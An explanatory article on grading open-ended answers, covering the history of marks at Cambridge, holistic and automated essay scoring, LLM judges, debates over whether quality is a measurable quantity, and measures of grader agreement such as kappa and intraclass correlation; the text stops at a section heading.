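# Grading open-ended answers when numerical scores fail

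## What open-ended answers are and how they are graded

An open-ended answer is a response in the respondent's own words for which no key can list every acceptable version. Essays, legal opinions, research proposals and most chatbot replies are open-ended. Anyone can mark replies to "How many metres are there in a mile?" by checking them against one number, but marking replies to "Should Britain give up the mile?" requires judgment.

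The *respondent* is the person or AI system that produced the answer, and the *grader* is the person or AI system that judges it. The grader usually gives each answer a *score*, a number meant to express its quality. A grader can also write comments, rank several answers, or say only which of two answers is better.

Few graders work from the answer alone. Many check it against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, usually with points or levels. Some compare it with a *reference answer*, a model solution. A reference answer leaves more to the grader's judgement than a key does, because it is only one of many good answers and the grader must decide how far a different answer may depart from it. Graders can form a single judgement of the whole answer, which is called *holistic* grading, or judge each criterion separately and combine the results, which is called *analytic* grading. An *LLM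 judge* is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, used as a grader.

### Cognitively complex respondents

How hard an answer is to grade depends on who gave it as well as on the question. If a beginner has learned only one method, the grader can look for that method. A respondent who thinks in more complex ways may reach a good answer by a route the examiner did not foresee. Cambridge once made some allowance for this. Candidates there could earn more than 100% with "a more elegant solution" than the standard one, according to Musgrave's *when tests changed*, a summary of the historian Christopher Stray's research. Presumably this worked because a mathematician can check an unfamiliar proof line by line. An unfamiliar argument in an essay on the causes of a war is much harder to check.

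The quality of a complex respondent's answer also depends partly on how its parts fit together. A legal opinion with nine sound paragraphs and a tenth that contradicts them is useless to the client, but a grader who marked each paragraph separately and added up the marks would give it nine out of ten.

An answer also reflects the respondent's guess about what the grader will reward, and an able respondent will usually guess better than a weak one. Writing for the examiner isn't cheating, and students did it long before computers did. Cambridge undergraduates once earned their degrees by disputing theses aloud in Latin, and according to Musgrave many of them relied on manuscript sets of standard arguments that students handed down from one generation to the next. William Whewell, who came second in the university's mathematical examination in 1816, wrote home that a great deal had depended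 on getting the most onto paper in the least time. According to rumour, the highest honours of 1845 went to someone who had practised fast writing.

### From ranking to marks

For most of their history, universities did not use numerical marks. Masters at medieval Paris heard a candidate dispute in public and either granted or withheld the licence to teach. According to Cambridge University Library's *Senate House examination*, Cambridge began an oral examination around 1725 to help rank candidates for the BA. Candidates wrote their answers from 1772, although examiners still dictated most of the questions. Cambridge introduced printed papers in 1827.

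John Jebb, a Cambridge don, described in 1772 how the examiners there ranked candidates. Two moderators, the presiding examiners, called candidates to a table in groups of six to ten and questioned them. Meanwhile, a senior member of each college took students of rival colleges aside, sometimes for an hour and a half, and reported to the moderators on their "absolute or comparative merit". Any other master of arts could do the same. The moderators pooled these reports over breakfast and dinner, and near the end of the second day they agreed on the top two dozen candidates.

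The letters of William Gooch, who competed with a candidate named Peacock for first place in 1791, show how contentious this could be. The examiners could not decide between the two men and called in another mathematician to examine only them. Peacock won, and one examiner, whom Gooch accused of bullying him and favouring his rival, put the margin at 5 to 4. Gooch replied that he and Peacock had compared notes and could prove that it was not even 20 to 19. Both sides were already arguing in ratios, although there were no agreed marks to settle the dispute.

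William Farish is usually said to have introduced numerical marks for individual questions at Cambridge in 1792, when he was a moderator. Examiners could then judge one question at a time and rank candidates by their totals. The evidence for the date is thin. The education writer Cormier, quoting Stray, traces the date to a short history of Cambridge engineering from 1967. Of that book's sources on Farish, only his 1837 obituary mentions marks. It credits him with classifying candidates by the number of marks they obtained, but gives no year. Cormier also found that the popular version, in which Farish invented grading to process more students and earn more money, is a much later embellishment.

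Marks were also tried outside Cambridge. Ezra Stiles experimented with them at Yale in 1786 and 1787 and gave up after student opposition that included a riot. The École Polytechnique in Paris adopted a marking system in 1805 and used it for oral examinations, so marks did not depend on written papers.

A ranking gives only the order of candidates, while marks also give the distances between them. In one year around 1863, the top Cambridge candidate had 7,634 marks out of a possible 17,000, the runner-up had 4,123, and the last of the honours candidates had 237. These totals alone don't show that the winner knew nearly twice as much mathematics as the runner-up, because that depends on what kind of scale the marks form. In 1802, Cambridge did not yet rely on totals alone. Examiners sorted candidates into brackets of roughly equal merit, and early on the last day a candidate could challenge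 anyone placed above him to a further examination.

The new method suited mathematics because two examiners can usually agree on whether a step is right. Schools and universities then extended marks to subjects in which the steps are less clear, where grades are still less reliable. According to *How reliable are exam grades?*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, the chance of receiving the "definitive" grade, based on senior examiners' marks, is almost 100% in mathematics and nearer 50% in English or history.

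### Essays, programs and language models

One response for essays was to stop counting points and have several people judge each essay as a whole. British researchers tested this in the mid-1930s with ten teachers marking each script. In 1939 the county of Devon began using four teachers per essay in its examination for eleven-year-olds, and continued for ten years. The practice never spread far in Britain, where examining bodies mostly used one marker with an analytic scheme and a supervisor who checked samples.

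Holistic scoring did better in the United States. The University of Chicago adopted a version around 1943 in which two readers scored each essay independently and a more experienced reader stepped in if their scores differed too much. Readers in such schemes usually train together first, often on anchor papers, which are sample essays that illustrate the levels of the scale. By 1980 at least 24 states assessed school writing, and the large majority used holistic scores. The method suits answers whose quality depends on how well their parts fit together. Its main drawback, and the most common complaint about it, is that a writer who gets a 3 on a six-point scale can't tell from the score what went wrong. It is also expensive, because every answer needs two or three paid readings.

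Cost was one attraction of *automated essay scoring*, the use of computer programs to score essays. Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, argued for it in 1966 and published results from a program called Project Essay Grade in 1968. The basic procedure starts with a set of essays that human readers have already scored. The program counts surface features of each one, such as its length or its number of subordinate clauses, and then finds the weights that best reproduce the human scores. In the simplest version the predicted score is

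score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where each x is a count and each b is a weight. To score a new essay, the program counts the same features and applies the same weights.

Such a program predicts the scores human readers would have given. It has no access to their reasons, and it reflects what they valued only to the extent that countable features correlate with it. The method works as well as it does because long essays with varied vocabulary tend to be better, but this tendency is easy to exploit, and critics have obtained high scores for deliberate gibberish. Page expected that a program would one day agree with each human judge better than the other human judges did. This made agreement with people the test of success, and it largely still is.

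The results of this test can be disputed. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, sponsored a public contest in essay scoring and a demonstration by nine vendors of scoring software. The investigators reported that the programs were as reliable as human readers. Critics pointed out that five of the eight sets of responses contained paragraphs rather than essays. In four of the sets, the official score was the higher of the two human scores whenever the readers disagreed, so a program could improve its results by rounding up. High-stakes tests that adopted the software tended to keep a human reader as well.

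An LLM judge doesn't need a set of scored essays on the same question. The user gives it the question, the answer and often a rubric or a reference answer, and it writes an assessment with a score or picks the better of two answers. It can respond to what an essay says, for instance by flagging a quoted figure that is wrong, which can't be done by counting subordinate clauses. AI developers now use LLM judges to evaluate far more answers from other models than a panel of people could read. They also use the verdicts in training, where the model being graded changes in response to its scores.

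### An invented example: the bridge

The following case is invented. A town must repair its old bridge or build a new one, and the respondent has to advise the council. The respondent gets this cost table:

| Option | Cost | Expected life | Builder's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | £4 million | 25 years | 15 years |
| New bridge | £12 million | 60 years | 30 years |

A sheet of traffic counts comes with it. In the busiest hour, 600 vehicles use the old bridge. Another crossing a mile upstream carries 500 in the same hour and has room for 1,400.

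The examiner expects respondents to divide cost by expected life. Ignoring interest, the repair costs £160,000 per year of use and the new bridge £200,000, so repair is the better choice unless traffic requires a bigger bridge. *Answer X* follows this reasoning and recommends repair. It is correct but rather plain, and it omits two minor points the examiner hoped to see.

*Answer Y* makes little use of the cost table. It adds the two traffic counts to get 1,100 and shows that the upstream crossing can carry all of that traffic. The town can therefore close the old bridge to vehicles and doesn't need to repair or replace it.

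*Answer Z* is polished and covers every point the examiner had in mind. But the writer misread a column and took the repair's 15-year guarantee for its expected life. This raises the repair's calculated cost to about £267,000 a year and makes the new bridge look cheaper, so Z recommends building it. A council that followed this advice would spend an extra £8 million at the outset.

Suppose three people grade the answers. An examiner with a ten-point rubric gives Z nine, X eight and Y three, taking one point off Z for the wrong figure. A teacher, who set the question to test whether students can weigh two options by cost, ranks X first. She puts Z second because its author clearly knows the method and slipped once, and Y last because its author never used the method. The town's engineer, who has to act on the advice, ranks Y first, X second and Z a distant third. All three graded carefully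 and noticed the error in Z.

So there may be no single quality for a score to measure. The teacher is judging command of a method, while the engineer is judging usefulness as advice, and each may be judging that quality correctly. If so, the average of their scores would measure something neither of them was judging.

Graders can agree closely and still fail to measure the right thing. If all three had used the examiner's rubric, they would probably have agreed that Z was best, and any measure of their agreement would have been high, but Z would still have been bad advice for the council. When graders disagree, they may have different aims, or one of them may only be tired or strict.

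All of this assumes that the graders can check what they read. Anyone can find the mistake in Z by going back to the table, though a grader with eighty scripts to finish by Friday may not do so. Y is harder to check, because the graders aren't told that it is right, as the example stipulates. They can add 600 and 500, but unless one of them knows the roads, they may have to take on trust whether the upstream junctions will cope or whether the detour is too long for an ambulance. Even so, a bridge is an easy case, because the council will find out within a year or two whether the traffic flows. On a fuzzy task, which has no clear criteria of success and on which reasonable experts may disagree, the graders may never get even that much help.

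## Whether the quality of an answer can be a quantity

Cambridge marks could show that one candidate knew nearly twice as much mathematics as another only if mathematical knowledge comes in amounts, as length and weight do. Essay scores raise a milder version of this problem. An essay scored 4 out of 5 is presumably better than one scored 3, but the difference in quality may not equal that between a 3 and a 2, and such differences may not be amounts at all.

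### Four kinds of scale

The usual names for these possibilities come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure a sensation, using Stevens's own loudness scale as its example, but its 19 members never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that they were really arguing about the meaning of "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they convey.

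| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that preserve this | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | All of these, and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

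Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C on either scale. But 20 is twice 10, while 68°F is not twice 50°F, so it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C. Lengths keep their ratios when converted from metres to feet because that conversion only multiplies.

Stevens concluded from this that a statistic suits a scale if it still holds after every change the scale allows. A mean therefore requires at least an interval scale, while a median, the middle score, requires only that scores can be ranked. A later version of his table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw test scores as ordinal. It lists standard scores, which testers rescale to a common average and spread, as interval, but with a question mark.

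Which of two essays has the higher mean score can depend on the numbers assigned to the rubric's levels. Suppose three graders use a rubric with five levels, numbered 1 to 5. Answer A gets 2, 2 and 5, and answer B gets 3, 3 and 2, so A has the higher mean. If the levels are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, B has the higher mean, even though the order of the levels and the graders' judgments haven't changed.

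| Answer | Original scores | Mean | Recoded scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 5 | 3.00 | 2, 2, 5 | 3.00 |
| B | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | 4, 4, 2 | 3.33 |

The new numbers are as reasonable as the old ones. They would suit a rubric where level 3 is the first to require a coherent argument, which makes the step from 2 to 3 matter far more than the step from 4 to 5. If the rubric fixes only the order of the levels, it gives no reason to prefer either set of numbers, so it doesn't determine which answer has the higher average.

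B has the higher median under both codings, and would under any other coding that kept the grades in the same order. But the median does not reflect A's 5, which may have come from the only grader who understood the answer.

Sometimes one answer has a higher mean than another however the levels are spaced. This happens when, with each answer's scores sorted from lowest to highest, one answer's score is at least as high in every place and higher in at least one, as with 3, 4, 4 against 2, 3, 4. A and B don't meet this condition, because B has the higher middle score and A has the higher top score.

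### Michell's objection

Stevens's scheme helps only if someone can find out which kind of scale a set of scores forms. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues that psychologists have mostly not tried. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, distinguishes the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute is a quantity from the instrumental task of devising a way to measure it. The scientific task comes first, because the attribute might not be a quantity.

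An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. If its levels are merely ordered, they are only higher or lower than one another. The levels of a quantity also differ by amounts that can be added. For example, if one length is greater than another, there is a third length equal to the difference. In the physical sciences, measuring means finding the ratio of such an amount to a unit. The claim that an attribute has this structure is an empirical hypothesis and may be false.

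Under Stevens's definition, the question of whether quality is a quantity hardly comes up, because a teacher who follows a rule when giving an essay a 4 has measured something. In the psychology library of a European university, Michell found 44 books that defined measurement. Thirty-nine of them used some form of Stevens's definition, and none used anything like the definition in the physical sciences.

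The practice of turning judgments of quality into numbers is older than Stevens. In 1910 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike asked competent judges to rank samples of children's handwriting and averaged the rankings into a scale of quality. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), he hoped that education would acquire units like those of physics. But averaging would have produced numbers whether or not handwriting quality comes in amounts, so the scale could not show that it does.

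In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) accuses researchers in mental testing of accepting their central hypothesis without testing it, and of failing to notice that they have done so. Michell adds that no psychological theory explains what would make one test question demand exactly twice the ability of another. Nobody seems to have such a theory for essays either. It is easy to explain why an essay that answers the question is better than one that doesn't, but very hard to explain what would make it one and a half times as good.

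Michell writes about abilities, personality traits and attitudes, while a grade may stand for the respondent's ability or for the quality of the text itself. The objection applies to both, because the equal spacing of the levels is an assumption that someone would have to check.

### Testing for quantity with rankings alone

We can show that lengths add by laying two rods end to end and checking that a third rod spans them both. We have no comparable way to combine two essays into one with their combined quality. Some physicists once concluded for this reason that psychological measurement was impossible. But temperatures don't add this way either, since combining two buckets of water at 20°C does not produce water at 40°C, and scientists still have good indirect evidence that temperature is a quantity.

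In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of indirect evidence based on rankings. They called it *conjoint measurement* because it scales two factors and their joint result at the same time. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, by Perline, Wright and Wainer, explains that the theory applies to outcomes that can only be ranked, such as the quality of answers. The question is whether numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that they preserve the ranking and each number is the sum of a contribution from each factor.

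Here is an invented case. Someone writes nine versions of an essay, combining three levels of reasoning (weak, fair, strong) with three levels of prose (muddled, readable, lucid). A grader ranks all nine without scoring any. One requirement is that better reasoning should improve the essay at every level of prose, and better prose at every level of reasoning. That tests only for order. The sharper requirement is *double cancellation*. Suppose the grader makes these two judgements:

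- Fair reasoning in muddled prose beats weak reasoning in readable prose.
- Strong reasoning in readable prose beats fair reasoning in lucid prose.

If quality is a sum, the first judgement means that going from weak to fair reasoning is worth more than going from muddled to readable prose. The second means that going from fair to strong reasoning is worth more than going from readable to lucid prose. So going all the way up in reasoning must be worth more than going all the way up in prose, and strong reasoning in muddled prose has to beat weak reasoning in lucid prose. In symbols, with r for the worth of each level of reasoning and p for the worth of each level of prose,

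r₂ + p₁ > r₁ + p₂ and r₃ + p₂ > r₂ + p₃ together give r₃ + p₁ > r₁ + p₃.

The condition gets its name from r₂ and p₂, which appear on both sides when one adds the inequalities and so cancel out.

A sensible grader might reject the last step because she thinks strong reasoning does little good when the reader can't follow the sentences. Her ranking of the nine essays could still be consistent, but no method of adding points for reasoning to points for prose would reproduce it. Changing the spacing of the points would not help, because double cancellation depends only on the order of the essays.

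Michell's 2008 article shows why the evidence comes from comparing essays that are each better on one factor. The order of the levels already predicts that a strong, clear essay will beat a weak, muddled one. But order alone doesn't determine which ranks higher when one essay is stronger and the other is clearer, so those rankings could show that quality has only an order and is not a quantity.

Neither passing nor failing the double cancellation test would be conclusive. Perline and colleagues point out that data can satisfy double cancellation and still not be additive, and that the data must meet further conditions when the factors have more levels. A failure may mean that the two factors interact, not that quality is not a quantity. Interaction is likely in open-ended answers because much of their quality depends on how the parts fit together.

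### Replies from the test modellers

Many specialists in testing think that Michell's charge misses them, because they use *item response models*, which relate the chance of a correct answer to the respondent's ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest of these, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960,

probability of a correct answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)),

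where θ is the respondent's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and e is about 2.718. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, and two units more to 88%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by e wherever on the scale it comes, so equal steps have a definite meaning. The Bradley-Terry model, which derives scores from pairwise comparisons, is a close relative.

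Perline and colleagues describe Rasch's model as conjoint measurement with chance built in. They tried it on the records of 490 people from a study of released American prisoners, treating nine yes-or-no facts, such as recent employment, as test questions. They also scaled the same data with a program that searched for the best additive representation, and the two methods' estimates of where people stood correlated at 0.997. The data passed some tests of the model, but six of the nine items failed a check of whether each item stayed equally difficult for people with low and high totals.

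In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) reply to an earlier version of Michell's charge. They concede that it applies to classical test theory, the older approach in which an observed score is a true score plus error, because that theory is hardly testable. But they say item response models can be tested, since researchers regularly reject them when they don't fit the data. Such a test bears on several assumptions at once, including the assumption of quantity, but the same is true of hypothesis tests in every science.

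They also explain how additivity could fail even if ability is a quantity. One question may be harder than another for highly intelligent people but easier for everyone else, because the highly intelligent people think of a more complicated answer than the tester's. Answer Y in the bridge example lost marks for a similar reason.

Michell was not persuaded that fitting a Rasch model shows that an attribute is a quantity. Test builders throw out questions that don't fit the model, so a good fit may show only that they chose well. The model also depends on error, whereas in other sciences removing error makes a measurement more precise. All the distances in a Rasch scale come from how often people make errors. Without lapses or lucky guesses, respondents would get every question below their level right and every question above it wrong, and the results would give only an order.

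The two sides are closer than the word "pathological" suggests. Michell says that modellers would escape the charge if they called quantity a provisional assumption that still needs investigating. On the other side, *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint measurement, but maintains that it could. Tests of that assumption are also becoming practical. In simulations from *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, a check for double cancellation often missed violations with 250 respondents but worked quite consistently with 1,000.

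None of this is much help to a teacher with thirty essays to grade. She has too few respondents for these tests, and each has written one long answer, while the models need many short ones. Even if the modellers are right about large examinations, that gives her no reason to think the levels of her own rubric are evenly spaced.

### Scores that only have to be useful

Others reply that a score can be useful without being a measurement in the physicist's sense. Moses quotes a standard 1968 textbook in which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick treat scores as interval measurements while admitting that the theory behind them supports only a ranking at best. They thought the practice should be judged by the "usefulness of the resulting scale". Even Stevens allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for averaging ordinal scores, because it often leads to fruitful results.

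*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells a story that Lord had earlier used to make fun of Stevens's rule. A professor who controls the supply of football shirt numbers is accused of giving the first-year students low ones. He protests that the numbers are only labels. The statistician he consults averages them anyway, because the accusation is that the numbers are too low, and remarks that "the numbers don't know where they came from". Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that the right statistic depends on the question one is asking, and that rules based on scale type exclude analyses that have proved valuable.

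This is correct when the points themselves decide the outcome. If a competition promises its prize to the essay with the most points, A wins with nine points to B's eight. But the recoding problem remains if the judges want to know which essay is better.

A score can also be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. Some education systems rate schools and teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise. Ballou (2009) points out in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that the models behind these ratings require a rise from 15 to 20 to represent the same gain as a rise from 25 to 30. If the two gains differ, the comparison between a school with weak pupils and one with strong pupils depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The same scores might still predict very well which pupils will cope with next year's course.

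### The argument against a single score

Uneven spacing would matter less if answers at least had a single true order. A common argument denies this too:

1. A score puts all answers in one order.
2. The quality of an open-ended answer has several dimensions.
3. No weighting of the dimensions is uniquely right.
4. So whoever chose the weights has imposed part of the order.

Scores put all answers in one order. Of any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal, and if 72 is above 71 and 71 is above 70, then 72 is above 70. A cautious reader can ignore a gap of one point, but an administrator who sorts a spreadsheet by score will rank answers by even the smallest gap.

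Quality clearly has several dimensions, since an essay can be accurate but badly organised, or original but wrong. Answers might still have a single order, just as rectangles differ in length and width but can be ranked by area. An answer that is better than another on every criterion ranks higher whatever positive weights the criteria are given. If the criteria were unrelated and had no ties, one answer would be better on all of them in a quarter of pairs with three criteria, but in only one pair in 32 with six. The share is presumably higher in practice, because people who reason well often write well too. Still, with more criteria, the order of more pairs will tend to depend on the weights.

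The choice of weights imposes only part of the order among answers, because the purpose of an answer rules out many weightings. A town council about to spend millions of pounds has no use for a weighting in which spelling outweighs the recommendation. Much of the disagreement over the bridge would disappear if the three graders first settled whether they were assessing a student or taking advice. Usually a range of weightings remains. Two examiners with the same purpose might reasonably give originality 20% or 30% of the marks. Some pairs of answers change places within that range, and the choice of weights imposes their order. The rest of the order stands, but weighted totals don't show which pairs would change places.

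One might hope to avoid weights altogether by asking which answer wins on most of the criteria. This can fail even when the ranking on each criterion is perfectly clear. Take three answers, P, Q and R:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P | Q | R |
| Originality | Q | R | P |
| Clarity | R | P | Q |

Suppose that, of three answers, P beats Q on accuracy and clarity, Q beats R on accuracy and originality, and R beats P on originality and clarity. A grader who prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria will prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, which is a cycle. There are 216 ways to rank three answers on three criteria without ties, and 12 of them, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. Cycles become more common as the number of answers grows.

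The cycle arises because majority rule leaves out the size of each lead. P might be far more accurate than Q and only slightly less original. To use that information, the grader has to decide how much accuracy makes up for a given loss of originality, which means choosing weights again.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

Even a grader who knows the purpose, the criteria and everything about two answers may be unable to rank them. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a comparison a hard case when one item is better in some respects, the other is better in others, and neither is obviously better overall. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) gives the example of choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

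Suppose a grader compares two research proposals. One is careful and almost certain to produce a modest result, and the other is bold and will probably fail. She thinks neither is better, so she might give both a 70, as if they were equal. Chang's *small-improvement argument* challenges this step. Suppose the careful team adds a useful control experiment, which makes their proposal slightly better than it was. If the two proposals had been equal, the improved one would now be better than the bold one, but the grader still doesn't think it is. So the proposals were not equal, and since neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) held between them.

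As Chang describes the debate, most philosophers have assumed that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two things can compare. In hard cases, some say that one of the three holds but we don't know which, some say that the items are incomparable, and some say that the words are too vague to settle the matter. Chang proposes a fourth relation, being *on a par*.

Ignorance is a serious rival explanation when the items are answers. If two bags of flour balance on a kitchen scale, and still balance after someone adds a grain to one, this doesn't show that their original weights differed, because the scale isn't sensitive enough to detect a grain. A grader may likewise fail to detect the value of one control experiment. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, denies that the cases of interest are cases of ignorance. That is plausible when someone compares how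 two drinks taste to her, since she is the authority on that. A grader has no such authority over the quality of a research proposal, and later results may prove her wrong.

The appeal to vagueness is just as hard to dismiss. "Better overall" may have no sharp boundary, like "heap", so a pair can remain a borderline case after one option improves slightly. Chang also argues that hard cases are at least comparable. A terrible bold proposal is clearly worse than the careful one, so those two are comparable. Suppose the terrible proposal is improved in tiny steps until it is as good as the real bold one. Chang argues that no tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the real pair must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap, and that it relies on the vagueness of "is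 comparable with". *Parity and Comparability* raises another objection to the same part of Chang's case.

Graders don't have to decide whether parity exists, but it matters whether they can't rank two proposals because they don't know enough. If so, a second reading or an expert's opinion may reveal which is better. If there is nothing to discover, more reading won't help, and the committee may as well choose on other grounds or draw lots. Giving both proposals a 70 doesn't show which situation the committee is in. When a grader can't choose between two proposals, she can at least apply the small-improvement test. If she would still have no preference after one of them was slightly improved, she should not report them as equal.

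### Uses that need less than a quantity

Many uses of grades remain valid despite these objections. Alfred Binet, whose 1905 test was meant to identify children who needed special help at school, conceded that it did not measure intelligence as one measures a line. According to Moses, he and his colleague Théodore Simon called it a classification, which for practical purposes was "equivalent to a measure". Many examinations today need even less. A licensing board mainly wants to know whether a candidate is fit to practise, which requires only one cut point.

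| Use | What the grades have to convey |
|---|---|
| Passing or failing one answer | Which side of a single line it falls on |
| Choosing 20 applicants out of 100 | That nobody left out is better than anyone chosen |
| Sorting answers into rough bands | Order between bands, but none within them |
| Averaging graders or questions | Differences that mean the same everywhere on the scale |
| Comparing gains by weak and strong students | The same, from the bottom of the scale to the top |
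| Calling one answer twice as good as another | Equal differences and a true zero |

The simpler uses of scores can still depend on the stronger assumptions without the grader noticing. If an examination has four essays and a pass mark of 50, the examiner adds four scores to get the total, so a different spacing of the levels could change who passes. Requiring candidates to pass three of the four essays avoids this. That rule still involves a choice to treat the essays as equally important, but the examiner only has to judge whether each essay passes.

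Bands, like the old Cambridge brackets, also suit answers that nobody can rank. A funding panel can put a careful proposal and a bold one in the same band without claiming they are equal, though it will still have to choose between them if it can fund only one. With bands, most disputes will be about proposals near the edge of a band.

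## What disagreement between graders means

A tired examiner may give the same essay 6 out of 10 on Friday and 8 on Monday. The teacher and the engineer in the bridge example also gave different verdicts, but they would probably have disagreed on any day. Both kinds of difference lower the *reliability* of a grade, which is its consistency across graders, occasions and, for an LLM judge, runs.

A reliable grade can still be wrong, as the bridge example showed. The *validity* of a grade is how well the evidence supports what people take it to mean and how they use it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, treats reliability as a precondition of validity, but the education researcher Pamela Moss has argued that validity is possible without reliability.

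### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which two graders agree, but it can mislead when nearly all answers get the same grade. Suppose two graders each pass or fail 100 answers, with these results:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 90 | 5 |
| First grader fails | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the answers. But each of them passes 95, and two people who passed 95 answers at random would agree about as often. Both would pass a given answer with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and both would fail it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which makes 90.5% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

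κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so these graders did slightly worse than chance. Each of them found five answers to fail, and they had none of the five in common.

If the graders had both passed 45 answers, both failed 45 and split on the other ten in the same way, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. The low kappa in the first case doesn't prove that the graders are bad at their job, because there may have been hardly any bad answers to find. But it does mean that their 90% agreement isn't evidence that they could find a bad answer.

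When a scale has more than two grades, researchers can use a weighted kappa, which counts a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 6 and a 1. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of graders. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

For numerical scores the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers. When every grader scores every answer, one common version is

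ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(graders) + V(rest)],

where V(graders) is the variance due to some graders being stricter than others overall, and V(rest) is whatever remains. Some versions leave out V(graders), because a grader who takes three points off everybody doesn't change the order. Those three points still matter to a candidate near the pass mark, as Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, points out. The result also depends on the answers. The same graders will look more reliable on a mixture of terrible and excellent essays than on a pile of decent ones.

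### How far graders disagree

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, put the same one-hour question into the contracts examinations of 16 American law schools. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and each professor then graded copies of all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation for a single professor was .58, but the mean of all their grades had a reliability of .96. The *Spearman-Brown formula* links the two figures:

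reliability of the mean of k graders = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r],

where r is the reliability of one grader. With r = .58 and k = 16, this gives 9.28 / 9.70, or .96. (Nagl counts 17 professors, which gives the same result after rounding.) Two such graders would reach .73, and it would take seven to reach .90.

Klein and Hart called .58 high agreement, while Nagl cites the same figure to show that graders disagree. The disagreement matters little to researchers who can average 16 grades, but it matters more to a student, who is normally graded by one professor.

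German law examinations look similar. In a mock exam that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 beginners' scripts using a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. That gap is larger than the usual difference between two correctors, because it widens as more people grade. If the grades for each script roughly followed a bell curve, two correctors picked at random would typically differ by about two points. When three reviewers graded 45 answers in BenGER, a benchmark of German legal case solutions, the single-grader intraclass correlation was .63.

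In a classic 1912 study, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 teachers. Brimi (2011) reports in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* that marks for a single paper ranged over 35 or 40 points, and that 22 teachers failed a paper the student's own teacher had passed. Brimi ran a similar study in one American school district, where 73 teachers scored the same essay out of 100. All of them had spent at least 16 hours learning to assess writing by the same list of traits, but their scores ranged from 50 to 96. Each teacher had to decide how many points a trait was worth, which may explain some of the range. Brimi concedes that the essay's topic, a case for banning abortion, may also have contributed.

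*What We Know About Grading* reports that when Starch and Elliott repeated their study in 1913, graders disagreed more over a mathematics examination than over the English papers, and most over one in history. The near-perfect reliability that HEPI reports for mathematics today is therefore probably due largely to detailed mark schemes.

Experts who grade AI systems disagree too. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 business experts to write 413 questions about management decisions in Europe and grade six AI models' answers. Two experts independently scored each answer on five general criteria, checked it against a list of requirements written for the question, and ranked it against the other models' answers. Arnal and colleagues compared two experts using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite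 orders.

| Ranking of the answers by | Tau between two experts |
|---|---|
| Direct preference | .34 |
| Scores on the five criteria | .35 |
| Requirements met | .43 |

A tau of .34 means two experts agreed on the order of about two pairs in three, where chance would give one in two. Yet the ranking of the six models was very stable. The ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient put the models in the same order, except that the harshest could not separate the top two. About 100 questions were enough to distinguish every model from its neighbour in the ranking at the 1% significance level. So graders can be good enough to compare models over hundreds of questions and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is good.

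### Disagreement as error

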